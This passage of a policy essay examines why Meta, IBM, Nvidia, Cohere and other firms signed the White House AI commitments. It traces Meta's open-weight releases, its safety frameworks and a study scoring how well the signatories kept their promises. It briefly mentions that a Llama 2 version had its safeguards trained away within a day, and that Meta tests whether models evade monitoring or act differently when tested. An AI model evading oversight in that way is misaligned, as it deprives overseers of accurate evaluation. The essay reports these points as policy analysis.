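Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 far more widely than the first model. It allowed commercial use and published much of the documentation that the senators had found lacking, including a long research paper and a guide to responsible use. Meta must have begun most of that work before June, so the letter can have prompted only part of it.

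Meta gave Llama 2 away to startups and researchers, but the licence was not open source in the strict sense. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest competitors, had to ask Meta for permission. Nobody could use Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model, and a separate policy listed forbidden uses. Five days after the White House ceremony, Zuckerberg told investors that large cloud companies reselling Llama 2 ought to share the revenue with Meta, although he didn't expect much money from this soon.

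### How an advertising company gains from cheap models

Meta earned nearly all its revenue from advertising. On an earnings call in April 2023, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had little reason to keep its AI tools proprietary because, unlike some competitors, it was not selling a cloud service. If the industry standardised on those tools, other people would improve them and Meta could use the improvements. He gave the example of Open Compute, a project through which Meta had shared its designs for data-centre equipment. Their wide adoption had helped lower Meta's costs.

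The reasoning applies to any product that becomes more valuable when something used alongside it gets cheaper. Meta's scarce asset is the attention of the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A language model can help them write posts, help businesses write advertisements, and run an assistant inside each app. If good models cost almost nothing, Meta can offer all this cheaply and sell advertising around it. Cheap models would hurt OpenAI, which charges for access to its own.

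Zuckerberg developed the argument in an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue. He also did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model, having spent years building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone. He expected the field to stay so competitive that opening a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", as Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quoted him.

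That last point depends on how Meta's models compare with its competitors'. A company loses little by publishing a model that is about as good as several others, but one with a clear lead would lose that lead. In 2023 Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4, so keeping it secret would have protected very little.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, wrote in January 2024 that openness was good for everyone and that "of course, Meta believes it's in our own interests too". In *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand*, he argued that openness led to better products and a flourishing market.

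### "Hype" and an "important first step"

On 19 July 2023, two days before the ceremony, Clegg told the BBC that the "hype" about AI's dangers had run somewhat ahead of the technology. He said the models Meta was publishing were far short of the kind that frightened people. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, had gone further the month before, calling the fear that AI would take over the world ridiculous.

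Clegg then went to the White House and praised the commitments, the most demanding of which concerned models more powerful than any released by then. According to FedScoop, he called the commitments "an important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails" and an example for other governments.

Clegg's two statements are compatible, since someone can think that today's models are fairly harmless and still accept precautions for later ones. He wrote much the same in January 2024, when he described current models as pattern-recognition systems with "a gigantic autocomplete capacity". He thought it was important to prepare for future risks, as long as this did not distract from present problems. LeCun's view is harder to reconcile with the frontier-risk framing. But the commitments also cover cyberattacks, bias and privacy, which people can want addressed without believing that AI could cause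 human extinction.

Meta may have had a practical reason to recommend the pledges to other governments. In July 2023 the European Union was negotiating a binding AI law. Governments that copied the White House instead would have a voluntary text with no limit on publishing weights. Clegg did not make this argument; it is an inference from Meta's interests.

His statement also called on technology companies to be "transparent about how their systems work" and to collaborate with academia and civil society. Every signatory could agree to that, but Meta could present the way it usually released models as an example.

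### What Meta told the British government

Meta (2023) explained its decision more fully in October 2023, in written answers to the British government for the AI Safety Summit. It wrote that it had joined the White House commitments because they reflected an industry consensus around "things that we have been building into our products for years", and it gave this reason in four answers. It also thought the commitments struck a reasonable balance between present concerns and possible future risks.

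Meta described open release as a way to make models safer, because thousands of outside contributors could find risks faster than its own staff and help reduce them. Meta had also tested Llama 2 before release, including for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It reported that its findings on weapons "were marginal and were mitigated".

The same paper contains some evidence against the argument. Meta cited the DEF CON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 hackers tested Llama 2 and other companies' models, as an example of outside red-teaming. The convention took place in August, several weeks after Meta published the weights. The hackers' findings could help Meta with its next model, but Meta could not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

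The British government had also asked how each company watched for patterns of misuse after release. Meta answered only "See response above", referring to its channels for reporting problems. For Llama, these were web pages and an email address for reporting licence violations. Amazon, by contrast, could point to the filters on its Bedrock service. Meta could monitor its own chatbots, but it couldn't see what other people did with Llama on their own computers.

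Meta committed to guarding the weights of unreleased frontier models. This was a meaningful promise after the LLaMA leak, even though it did not restrict approved releases.

Meta also did not promise to publish everything. It told the British government that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". At a London event in 2024, Joelle Pineau, its vice president of AI research, said Meta had built a speech generator but decided not to release it openly because the potential for misuse was too great, according to City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept*.

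### Weights that nobody can recall

The best argument against Meta's approach is that publication is irreversible. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". If OpenAI finds people using ChatGPT to plan crimes, it can change the model, block them or withdraw the service. A company that has published its weights can release a safer version, but criminals can keep the old one. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, as someone did with a version of Llama 2 within a day of its release.

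Meta's first reply was that openness invites scrutiny. Clegg argued in January 2024 that thousands of developers would find problems that "teams holed up inside company siloes" would take much longer to solve. He added that openness let academics and journalists check big companies' claims instead of trusting them. This second argument is stronger, because researchers with the weights can study a model in ways its maker might not have chosen, which would have been useful even to the senators. But finding a weakness doesn't remove it from copies already in circulation.

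Clegg also told the audience in London that people would not accept a world in which AI stayed in the "clammy hands" of a few rich Californian companies. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that openness would prevent this concentration of power, according to Fortune (2025). He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, objected in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

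Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for cybersecurity. A defender with a good model and plenty of computers can find and fix flaws before attackers reach them, at least in software that people keep up to date. The argument is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch a whole population. Zuckerberg seemed to recognise this difference in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He called for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk, noted that such attacks had been rare, and wanted governments to control dangerous materials. If harmful cases began to appear, he wrote, "then we should adjust our strategy". A company that runs its own model can change how that model is used, but one that has published the weights can only change what it does with the next model.

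### Which motives fit?

Meta's stated motive was that the commitments matched what it already did. Outsiders can infer at least four others from its position in 2023.

An obvious possible reason is that Meta wanted recognition as a leading AI company. Officials had left it out of the White House meeting in May, and the scope clause listed none of its models among the leaders. In July Clegg stood with the heads of the companies that had attended the May meeting, and in October Meta told the British that the commitments had been "built with input from leading AI companies". Meta stayed outside the Frontier Model Forum until May 2024, which would weaken this explanation if it had turned down a chance to join sooner, but no public record shows whether it had one. Meta also had another good way to win recognition, since developers were already building on Llama.

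A wish to protect open weights from a stricter rule fits the events of that summer better. Two senators had just asked Meta when it would withhold a model, Altman wanted a regulator, and Microsoft was proposing licences that would be hard to apply to published weights. Microsoft was also a launch partner for Llama 2, so it may not have seen a conflict. The commitments gave Meta an official standard that it could meet without changing how it released models. This explanation would be much weaker if Meta had supported a licence or offered to accept limits on publication, but the public evidence suggests that it opposed such rules. In London in 2024, Clegg criticised regulators for a "crude rule of thumb" that placed more requirements on models above a certain size, and in 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Both events came later, however, and no document from July 2023 shows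 Meta asking for the word "unreleased" or explaining that it signed to prevent a law.

Meta also had a reputation to repair. It owned the largest social networks, and Biden regretted that government had been slow to deal with social media. A ceremony about responsible technology offered Meta better publicity than it usually got in Washington. If repairing its reputation had been a leading aim, one would expect Meta to present the pledge as a lesson learned from Facebook and Instagram, but Clegg's statement did not mention either. The publicity did not help for long. In November six senators from both parties demanded documents on what Meta's executives had known about its platforms' effects on health, after a whistleblower's testimony and a court filing about harm to children, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Bipartisan Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg*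 (2023). Meta may still have hoped to improve its reputation, but there is little sign that this motive was specific to the AI pledge.

The explanation that the pledge required little of Meta is better supported than any of these, though it is less a motive than a reason not to refuse. Llama 2 fell outside the promises that applied only to certain models, and Meta said the rest described its existing practice. Proof that Meta had delayed a release or hired a new testing team because of the pledge would count against this explanation. The pledge could also require more of Meta as its models improved. When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it compared the largest version with the best closed models. If the pledge's "frontier" is read as fixed at July 2023, that version was probably covered, so Meta would have owed outside testing and a public report before it gave the weights away.

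The best explanation is that Meta signed for protection and because the pledges required almost nothing of it. It needed an answer to the question the senators had asked, and the White House offered one. Meta probably welcomed the recognition too.

### A rule for withholding models

Meta first published a general answer to that question in February 2025, in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which sorted models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose change log shows how the required responses changed.

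| Risk level | Response in February 2025 | Response in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The labels became softer. At the two upper levels, Meta may now go ahead if it has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For models at the critical level, it promises to protect the weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

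The new version is stricter in other respects. Under the old standard, a model reached the upper levels only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it usually only has to "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should qualify. Meta also promised to publish a report with each frontier release, covering its tests and the reasons for its decision. It added loss of control to the dangers it tests for, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and now checks whether a model can evade monitoring or behave differently when it knows it is being tested. LeCun had dismissed fears of this general kind in 2023, but by 2026 both he and Clegg had left the company.

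The framework also defines a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. Clegg had called similar rules crude, although Meta combines its threshold with a test of what the model can do.

The most important part for open weights is what Meta assumes about attackers. It assumes they can only send cleverly worded requests to a model kept on its own servers, but can also retrain a model whose weights it plans to publish. Meta will therefore give such a model extra training in dangerous subjects itself, to estimate the most harm someone could do with it. In doing so, Meta is accepting the critics' main factual point, that safeguards in a published model may not last.

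If Meta took the test seriously, it would keep some models closed. Suppose a model contains enough knowledge of biology to give real help with a weapon and is safe only because it refuses to answer. Outsiders could train the refusals away, so Meta should judge the safeguards inadequate for an open release, even if they are good enough for a chatbot on its own servers. It could publish the weights safely only if the underlying model lacked the knowledge. However, the framework does not explicitly ban such releases, and it leaves the final decision to one of two Meta executives. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. That would be a stronger check, though Meta is, as he acknowledged, controlled by its founder.

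### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg began to qualify his support for openness before he changed course. According to Fortune, he said on a podcast in 2024 that opening a model might not be safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, noted that this wording was significant because he had argued so strongly for openness.

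By then Meta's position in the industry had also changed. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which had signed the White House commitments in the second round. Meta made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

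Wang's group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 6 per cent. Developers who had built their projects on Llama were unhappy.

In August Meta partly reversed itself. It published Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model only five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). It kept the promise in October, announcing the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). In between, it released Muse Spark 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish that model's weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

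| Model | First released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Published on 15 October 2026 |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Published at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed at launch |

Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced released model when Zuckerberg promised to open it. By the time Meta did so, about ten weeks after the model's launch, it had released two stronger ones. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that Meta acknowledged the open model was less capable than Muse Wonder, which had come out three days earlier. Meta was now publishing the weights of good models but not those of its best one.

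Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged the open model the strongest American one of the time by a clear margin. Because it can run on two Apple desktop computers, where Meta can't monitor it, Meta gave it extra safety training. The company reported that the model met the release thresholds in a newer version of its framework. Meta published detailed results with the model, but the full evaluation report was still to follow. Releasing a model before its full report matters more when the model is open, because Meta can't take the weights back if outside experts find a mistake in the report.

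### How firmly did Meta believe in openness?

Safety alone does not explain the changes very well. If the first Muse Spark had been too dangerous to publish, it would be odd for Meta to publish a newer version six months later. The extra safety training might explain some of the delay, but users of an open model can try to remove the safeguards it adds.

Commercial reasons fit the dates better. Meta had spent billions to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a strong model was now worth protecting in a way Llama 2 had not been. Returning to openness also had commercial advantages. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models had fallen short, reassure investors and set itself apart from closed competitors. Patience saw openness as a way to get Meta's models onto hardware the company does not control. Openness also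 gave Zuckerberg a political argument, since he could present Meta as America's answer to Chinese open models and ask Washington to remove restrictions on training data.

One of Zuckerberg's requests departed from Meta's position in 2023. The Llama 2 licence had protected Meta from imitators by forbidding people to use the model's output to improve a competing model. By August 2026 Meta wanted to be free to learn from others, and Zuckerberg defended distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

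Zuckerberg's essay also describes Meta's motives less fully than he had described them to investors. According to PPC Land, it never mentions advertising in more than 6,500 words. Its main theme is the balance of power, and he warns that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. A critic at Platformer objected that this turns AI safety into a question of who has the systems, when the more urgent question is whether anybody can control them. Meta's closed models do not quite contradict Zuckerberg's warning, because people can use Muse Wonder through Meta even though they cannot download it. But OpenAI and Anthropic distribute most of their models the same way, and Zuckerberg presents Meta as the alternative to them.

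Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, gave a more practical account in 2026. He told Big Technology that having an excellent model "doesn't mean you win", because a company also needs products, distribution and a good experience for consumers. Zuckerberg had told investors something similar in 2023. But Bosworth added that Meta was renting models from some of its competitors, the dependence Zuckerberg had hoped open models would prevent.

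Since at least October 2023, Meta had reserved the right to keep some models closed, so its later conduct broke no promise. It seems to have preferred openness as long as it gained more from sharing its models than from keeping them closed, so it is unlikely to have signed the White House commitments mainly to defend a principle. It had more reason to protect its freedom to decide whether to release each model, which the commitments allowed it to keep.

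## Why did companies that doubted frontier risks still join?

Like Meta's leaders, Nvidia's chief scientist thought that people exaggerated the dangers of AI. On 12 September 2023, the day Nvidia and seven other companies joined the White House commitments, he told a Senate subcommittee that uncontrollable AI was science fiction.

Officials wanted a more varied group for the September round. The July signatories trained large AI systems, a senior official told CNN. The September round added companies that did "business to business" or creative work (Saenz, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*). Nvidia designed chips; IBM, Salesforce and Cohere served businesses; Palantir and Scale AI worked with data; and Adobe and Stability AI made image generators. Apple signed in July 2024.

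Of these nine companies, IBM, Nvidia and Cohere voiced clear doubts in public, though they did not all doubt the same thing.

### What IBM, Nvidia and Cohere doubted

IBM mainly objected to regulating AI models instead of their uses. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, testified in May 2023 at the hearing where Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a new regulator. Montgomery (2023) argued in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* that people can use a wrench to build a desk or an aeroplane, but the rules for those products depend mainly on their use, not on the wrench. IBM's approach, which it called "precision regulation", would apply the strictest rules to uses such as decisions about credit, housing and jobs, and would require companies to test high-risk systems for bias. Montgomery thought abandoning this approach because of chatbots would be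 "a serious error". She also saw no need for the six-month pause in AI development that Elon Musk and others had requested in a March open letter, because "these systems are within our control today".

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said in August that he did not think pausing or licensing AI altogether would be effective (Business Insider India, 2023). But in October he told the Sunday Times that fears about national security were "well founded" and that terrorists' use of AI, including for bioterrorism, was "a good topic to worry about" (Armitage, 2023). IBM therefore accepted much of the concern about frontier risks, specifically the concern about misuse, but disagreed that AI was slipping out of control and that licensing was the remedy.

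Nvidia doubted that people would lose control of AI. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) argued that a model can do only what people train it to do and can affect only what they connect it to. A model that answers questions might explain how to fly an aircraft, but it could not take one over. He concluded that people would always decide how much power an AI had. His argument shows that people can keep control, but they might still fail to, since a company may connect a model to more systems than it should.

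Dally was less dismissive of frontier models in general. He warned that they might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities" and wanted developers to make sure the models were safe before releasing them. When Senator Blumenthal questioned him, he said that by science fiction he meant uncontrollable general intelligence, not autonomous systems more broadly. He recommended keeping people involved in every critical application of autonomous systems, according to a summary of the hearing by Tiber Creek Group (2023).

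Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was the most scornful of the three. In June 2023 he called debates about human extinction "an absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). He worried more about fake accounts flooding social media and patients trusting a chatbot's medical advice. Just after signing the commitments, he told Axios (2023) that much of what bad actors could do with open models was "very real", but that extreme scenarios distracted people from more likely problems such as misinformation, phishing and leaks of private data.

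A month later, Cohere went further in its submission to a Senate forum, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), suggesting that existential fear was "a convenient distraction for incumbents". Cohere had an interest in this view because it was a startup competing with better-known laboratories for business customers who cared about data privacy.

### The companies that expressed no such doubt

Scale AI took nearly the opposite position, arguing in *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that evaluation and safety work had to advance together with the capabilities of frontier models. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, was hardly a sceptic either, since he had signed the March letter asking for a pause.

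Adobe and Salesforce mostly discussed the problems closest to their products, such as fake images, bias and customer trust. Akash Jain, the president of Palantir's US government business, welcomed talks about safeguards "without stopping AI development", according to FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. That suggests some concern about heavy regulation but does not show what he thought of the dangers. Apple's view is the hardest to judge because Reuters reported the White House's announcement that it had signed, but Apple's reasons remain unclear.

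A company that said nothing about catastrophic risks from AI did not necessarily take them seriously. Adobe, for example, could sell design software for years without needing an opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

### A pledge about ordinary harms

The sceptics may have signed because much of the text deals with problems they already took seriously, so they could sign without changing their minds. The White House included fake images, bias, privacy and the protection of children in both the July and September texts. Gomez was worried about data privacy, and Montgomery had told the senators that bias and misinformation were the right things to ask about.

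The commitments also addressed the concerns of people worried about catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on severe AI risks, strongly supported them in July in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. It highlighted tests for dangerous capabilities, including self-replication (a model making copies of itself) and help with biological weapons. The September text kept those tests, and a sceptical company could not have missed them. Only one of its five areas for red-teaming covers social harms such as bias. The others are weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, and self-replication.

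Adobe is the clearest example of a company that stood to gain from the pledge, which gave official support to a labelling effort Adobe already led and committed other companies to build labels too. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, said that Adobe had worked on responsible AI for four years, including leading an initiative to identify content that people had made or edited with AI. "We need that momentum from the White House," he said in Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023). Adobe also used the occasion to promote the FAIR Act, a proposed law to protect people's rights to their digital likeness.

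Nvidia does not fit this explanation well. Dally called the commitments "a solid start" at the end of his remarks about frontier models. He discussed bias and discrimination elsewhere in his testimony, mostly as matters that existing employment and lending laws already covered.

### What the promises cost

Nvidia's signature is easier to explain by how little the pledges required of it. They covered models, and Nvidia earned its money from chips. It did not have to find out who was buying its chips or what they were training. Microsoft's plan for licensed data centres, which Brad Smith defended at the same hearing, would have affected Nvidia's business much more directly because those data centres were full of its products.

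Dally also told the senators that no company or nation controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development, because buyers abroad had alternatives to American computing platforms. The claim suited Nvidia, since a government that saw Nvidia's chips as a chokepoint would have a reason to restrict their sale.

Companies could also count work they were already doing. In a 2024 progress summary, Salesforce cited a bounty programme of more than $18.9 million for the promise to reward people who report flaws. The programme covered its technology in general, but the pledge allowed companies to add AI to an existing programme. For the promise on labelling AI-generated images, Salesforce described more than 350 ethics reviews of its products but no watermark. It also reported some substantial testing, with 19 red-teaming exercises by staff and two by outsiders, which had helped to reduce toxic, biased or unsafe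 output in one marketing feature by 35 per cent.

The second-round companies faced little public accountability for their promise to guard model weights, since they could evidently sign it and then publish nothing showing how they were keeping it. When Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the signatories had kept the promise, all eight second-round companies scored zero, as did Apple. The researchers counted only what each company had published by the end of 2024, so a zero does not mean that its security was poor.

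A light burden is a poor explanation for why Cohere joined. Language models were its whole business, and the September scope clause was likely to cover each new flagship model. Testing those models would also take a larger share of a startup's time than of IBM's. Cohere seems to have known this, because it asked the Senate for compliance duties "proportional to scale and sophistication".

### Government customers and absent companies

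Companies that sold to the government had a further reason to sign. When the White House announced the second round, it said officials would soon publish draft guidance on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. Suppliers could guess that these agencies might check whether a company had signed.

Palantir fits this explanation best because governments were among its main customers. It sent Jain, who ran its US government business, to the White House, and his statement linked the commitments to "open competition" and American leadership in technology. IBM also paid attention to federal buyers. When President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October, IBM's chief executive, Krishna, welcomed its focus on how the government buys AI, because the state's "massive purchasing power" could set a standard (*IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*).

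Cohere used its signature as a credential almost immediately. It told the Senate forum that it was the only developer of large language models that had signed both the White House's September text and Canada's voluntary code. In the same submission, it asked federal agencies to buy AI from newer companies and to disclose how their purchases supported a diverse industry.

Oracle shared a Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but unlike them it never signed the pledges. If a missing signature had seriously threatened government sales, Oracle should have been eager to join. AMD and Intel didn't sign either, so Nvidia would not have stood out among chipmakers by staying away.

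The government-sales part of the explanation also fits Apple badly. Apple sold mainly to consumers and stayed out for a year. Its timing does suggest some worry about standing out if it didn't sign, because it joined soon after introducing Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features. Before then, few people would have expected Apple to make promises about such products.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Musk's new company xAI were also absent. Musk was due to join a Senate forum on AI the day after the second signing, according to Saenz, so he was part of the debate in Washington. The White House did not explain in its announcement why these companies were missing. Some may never have had the chance to sign. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* referred to smaller AI companies "that haven't been included in the White House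 conversations".

### A voice against stricter rules

Morrison Foerster also thought the pledge might either show lawmakers what kind of regulation the industry would support or "perhaps forestall regulation". A company that opposed licences could be happy with either result.

This explanation fits IBM better than any other second-round company. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), IBM told senators in June 2023 that it wanted a federal law that would override state laws on the same subjects and be enforced by regulators rather than through private lawsuits. It saw no need for a new system of liability for harm caused by AI. IBM did support some binding duties, including disclosure to consumers and assessments of high-risk systems, so it was not simply trying to avoid regulation. But the White House text gave it a public example of AI policy without licensing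 requirements.

IBM kept arguing for the same position after it signed. Krishna said at the White House event for the executive order that open innovation was the best way to deal with concerns about AI safety. In April 2025 an IBM official was still urging governments to support open innovation and "not an AI licensing regime", according to the Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper.

Signing probably added little to IBM's influence. Montgomery had testified to the Senate four months before IBM signed, and Musk received an invitation to the forum without signing. At most, signing made IBM's arguments against licences more respectable, because the company could point to its own safety promises.

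Scale AI had little reason to resist stricter rules. It sold model testing, so a law requiring more tests would probably have brought it more customers. The White House had also chosen it to build the platform hackers used to test leading models at the DEF CON convention that August.

### The AI Alliance

Less than three months after the second signing, IBM and Meta showed how little the shared text had settled. On 5 December 2023 they launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations. The alliance planned to develop safety tests, support open models and encourage a wider choice of AI chips. It would also produce material for policymakers on "precision regulation", the phrase Montgomery had used in the Senate.

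According to Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, the Alliance was apparently an attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. IBM's head of research, Darío Gil, complained to Weiss that the year's conversation had focused on "a very small number of institutions". When Weiss asked which ones, he replied, "You know who." All four companies Weiss named had signed the same promises as IBM.

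By then the industry had split over openness, according to *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023). Microsoft and OpenAI had called for licences, IBM opposed them, and Meta wanted to keep publishing model weights. The AI Alliance did not formally oppose licensing when it launched, and its members had not yet decided how to govern the group. But its founders clearly wanted governments to hear from companies that disagreed with Microsoft and OpenAI.

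Of the fifteen companies that had signed by then, only IBM, Meta and Stability AI joined the Alliance at its launch. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* lists Nvidia and Cohere among the absent companies. Both shared some of IBM's scepticism about runaway AI, so that scepticism was not enough to bring companies together. Nvidia may have had a commercial reason to stay away, because its competitors AMD, Intel and Cerebras were members and would benefit at its expense from a wider choice of chips.

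The camps had changed by July 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter supporting open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft and Palantir were among the first to sign, and Cohere, OpenAI and Google followed, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Anthropic was the main exception. Cohere had by then begun publishing the weights of its most powerful models, which gave it an interest in supporting open weights that it had lacked in 2023.

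### Were the doubts sincere?

One interpretation of the signatures is that the companies' doubts were insincere. If Nvidia thought uncontrollable AI was science fiction, it had no obvious reason to promise to check whether its models could copy themselves. On this view, executives dismissed the danger to avoid regulation and acknowledged it to look responsible.

A company can accept a precaution without accepting the forecast behind it. An executive who thinks a new model is very unlikely to help someone make a biological weapon may still find a few weeks of testing worthwhile, because the test costs little and a mistake would be terrible. In his testimony, Dally rejected the idea of AI escaping human control but still wanted developers to look for hidden abilities before release.

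If the sceptics reasoned this way, they should have objected more to more expensive precautions, and they did. IBM signed up to testing but opposed licences for models. Gomez signed too, although he had dismissed a six-month pause as "not plausibly implementable". He told Axios that he would welcome guidelines on safeguards for medical or legal uses, because they would make Cohere's customers more comfortable using its models. Dally even supported licences for AI services in high-risk sectors such as medicine. That was closer to IBM's idea of regulating uses than to Microsoft's plan, because companies and professionals in those sectors often needed licences already.

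Gomez also kept repeating his doubts after he signed. In November 2023 he wrote to his staff that Cohere was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators", according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023). Deschamps's *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios* reports that he was still sceptical at a Toronto conference in 2024. This consistency makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though his doubts also helped Cohere present itself as the practical choice for businesses.

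It is harder to be confident that the sceptics meant all of their promises. A company has less reason to look hard for a danger it considers imaginary, and the September text let red-teamers skip dangers that were not relevant to a model. An executive who thought AI could never escape human control might sincerely decide that a test for self-replication was irrelevant.

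## Does what the companies did afterwards reveal why they signed?

Outsiders can partly check whether the sceptics ran the tests they had promised. Wang and colleagues studied all sixteen signatories and found that by the end of 2024 only Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of them a sceptic, had published evidence of red-teaming for every danger in the pledge, including self-replication.

Findings like this might help separate sincere signers from strategic ones. A sincere signer meant to keep its promises even when doing so was against its interests, while a strategic signer wanted the benefits of the announcement and would keep only the promises that were in its interests anyway.

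### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

Wang and colleagues asked 30 questions about each company and answered yes only if the company's own public documents gave enough evidence. They ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024. The two scorers disagreed at first on about a quarter of the answers, and the whole team settled those.

The table gives the totals that follow from the answers in Wang and colleagues' appendix.

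| Company | Round | Frontier Model Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | First | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | First | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | First | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon | First | Yes | 66.7% |
| Meta | First | Yes | 66.7% |
| IBM | Second | No | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | Second | No | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | Second | No | 50.0% |
| Palantir | Second | No | 46.7% |
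| Cohere | Second | No | 43.3% |
| Adobe | Second | No | 36.7% |
| Inflection | First | No | 36.7% |
| Scale AI | Second | No | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | Second | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | 2024 | No | 13.3% |

The published mean is 53.3%, but the appendix gives 53.1%, because one of the paper's charts includes a point for Scale AI that is missing from the detailed answers.

The companies did best where disclosure also served their business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which is a form of advertising, and fifteen listed forbidden uses. Only five published tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons. None had a lasting programme to help ordinary citizens understand AI, although the eighth promise includes one.

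### Why the weight-security scores are so low

Three of the questions concern model weights. The researchers asked whether a company described security controls specifically for its weights, ran a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limited access to staff who needed it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got two points out of three, and Amazon and Google each got one.

The paper gives the average for this promise as both 17% and 22.9% because it scores Palantir in two different ways. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which makes the average 16.7%. The appendix gives Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. That raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies with zero. Leaving Palantir out gives 17.8%, so about 17% is the better summary of what the other companies disclosed.

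Meta scored zero because it had said it intended to protect unreleased weights but hadn't shown that it did. Anyone could already download its flagship model at the time, Llama 3.3, so that model's weights no longer needed protecting. Meta could have protected them carefully until release and still scored zero.

IBM also scored zero. It sold security services of this kind but did not say that it used them when training its own models. It would be odd for a company to sell such protection and leave its own models exposed, so IBM probably scored zero more because it disclosed nothing than because its security was bad. Wang and colleagues accepted that publishing every detail could help thieves. But for each question, at least one company had given an answer, so the others could probably have said something.

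A zero for bug bounties is more informative, because a company has little reason to keep quiet about a programme that works only if outsiders know about it. Eight of the sixteen companies earned no points for this promise, though all seven first-round companies earned at least one. Cohere mentioned an invitation-only programme but gave too little detail for the public to judge it. Salesforce got no credit for its large bounty programme because it did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems. These omissions suggest that several companies gave little attention to a promise that was fairly cheap to keep.

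### What a high score leaves open

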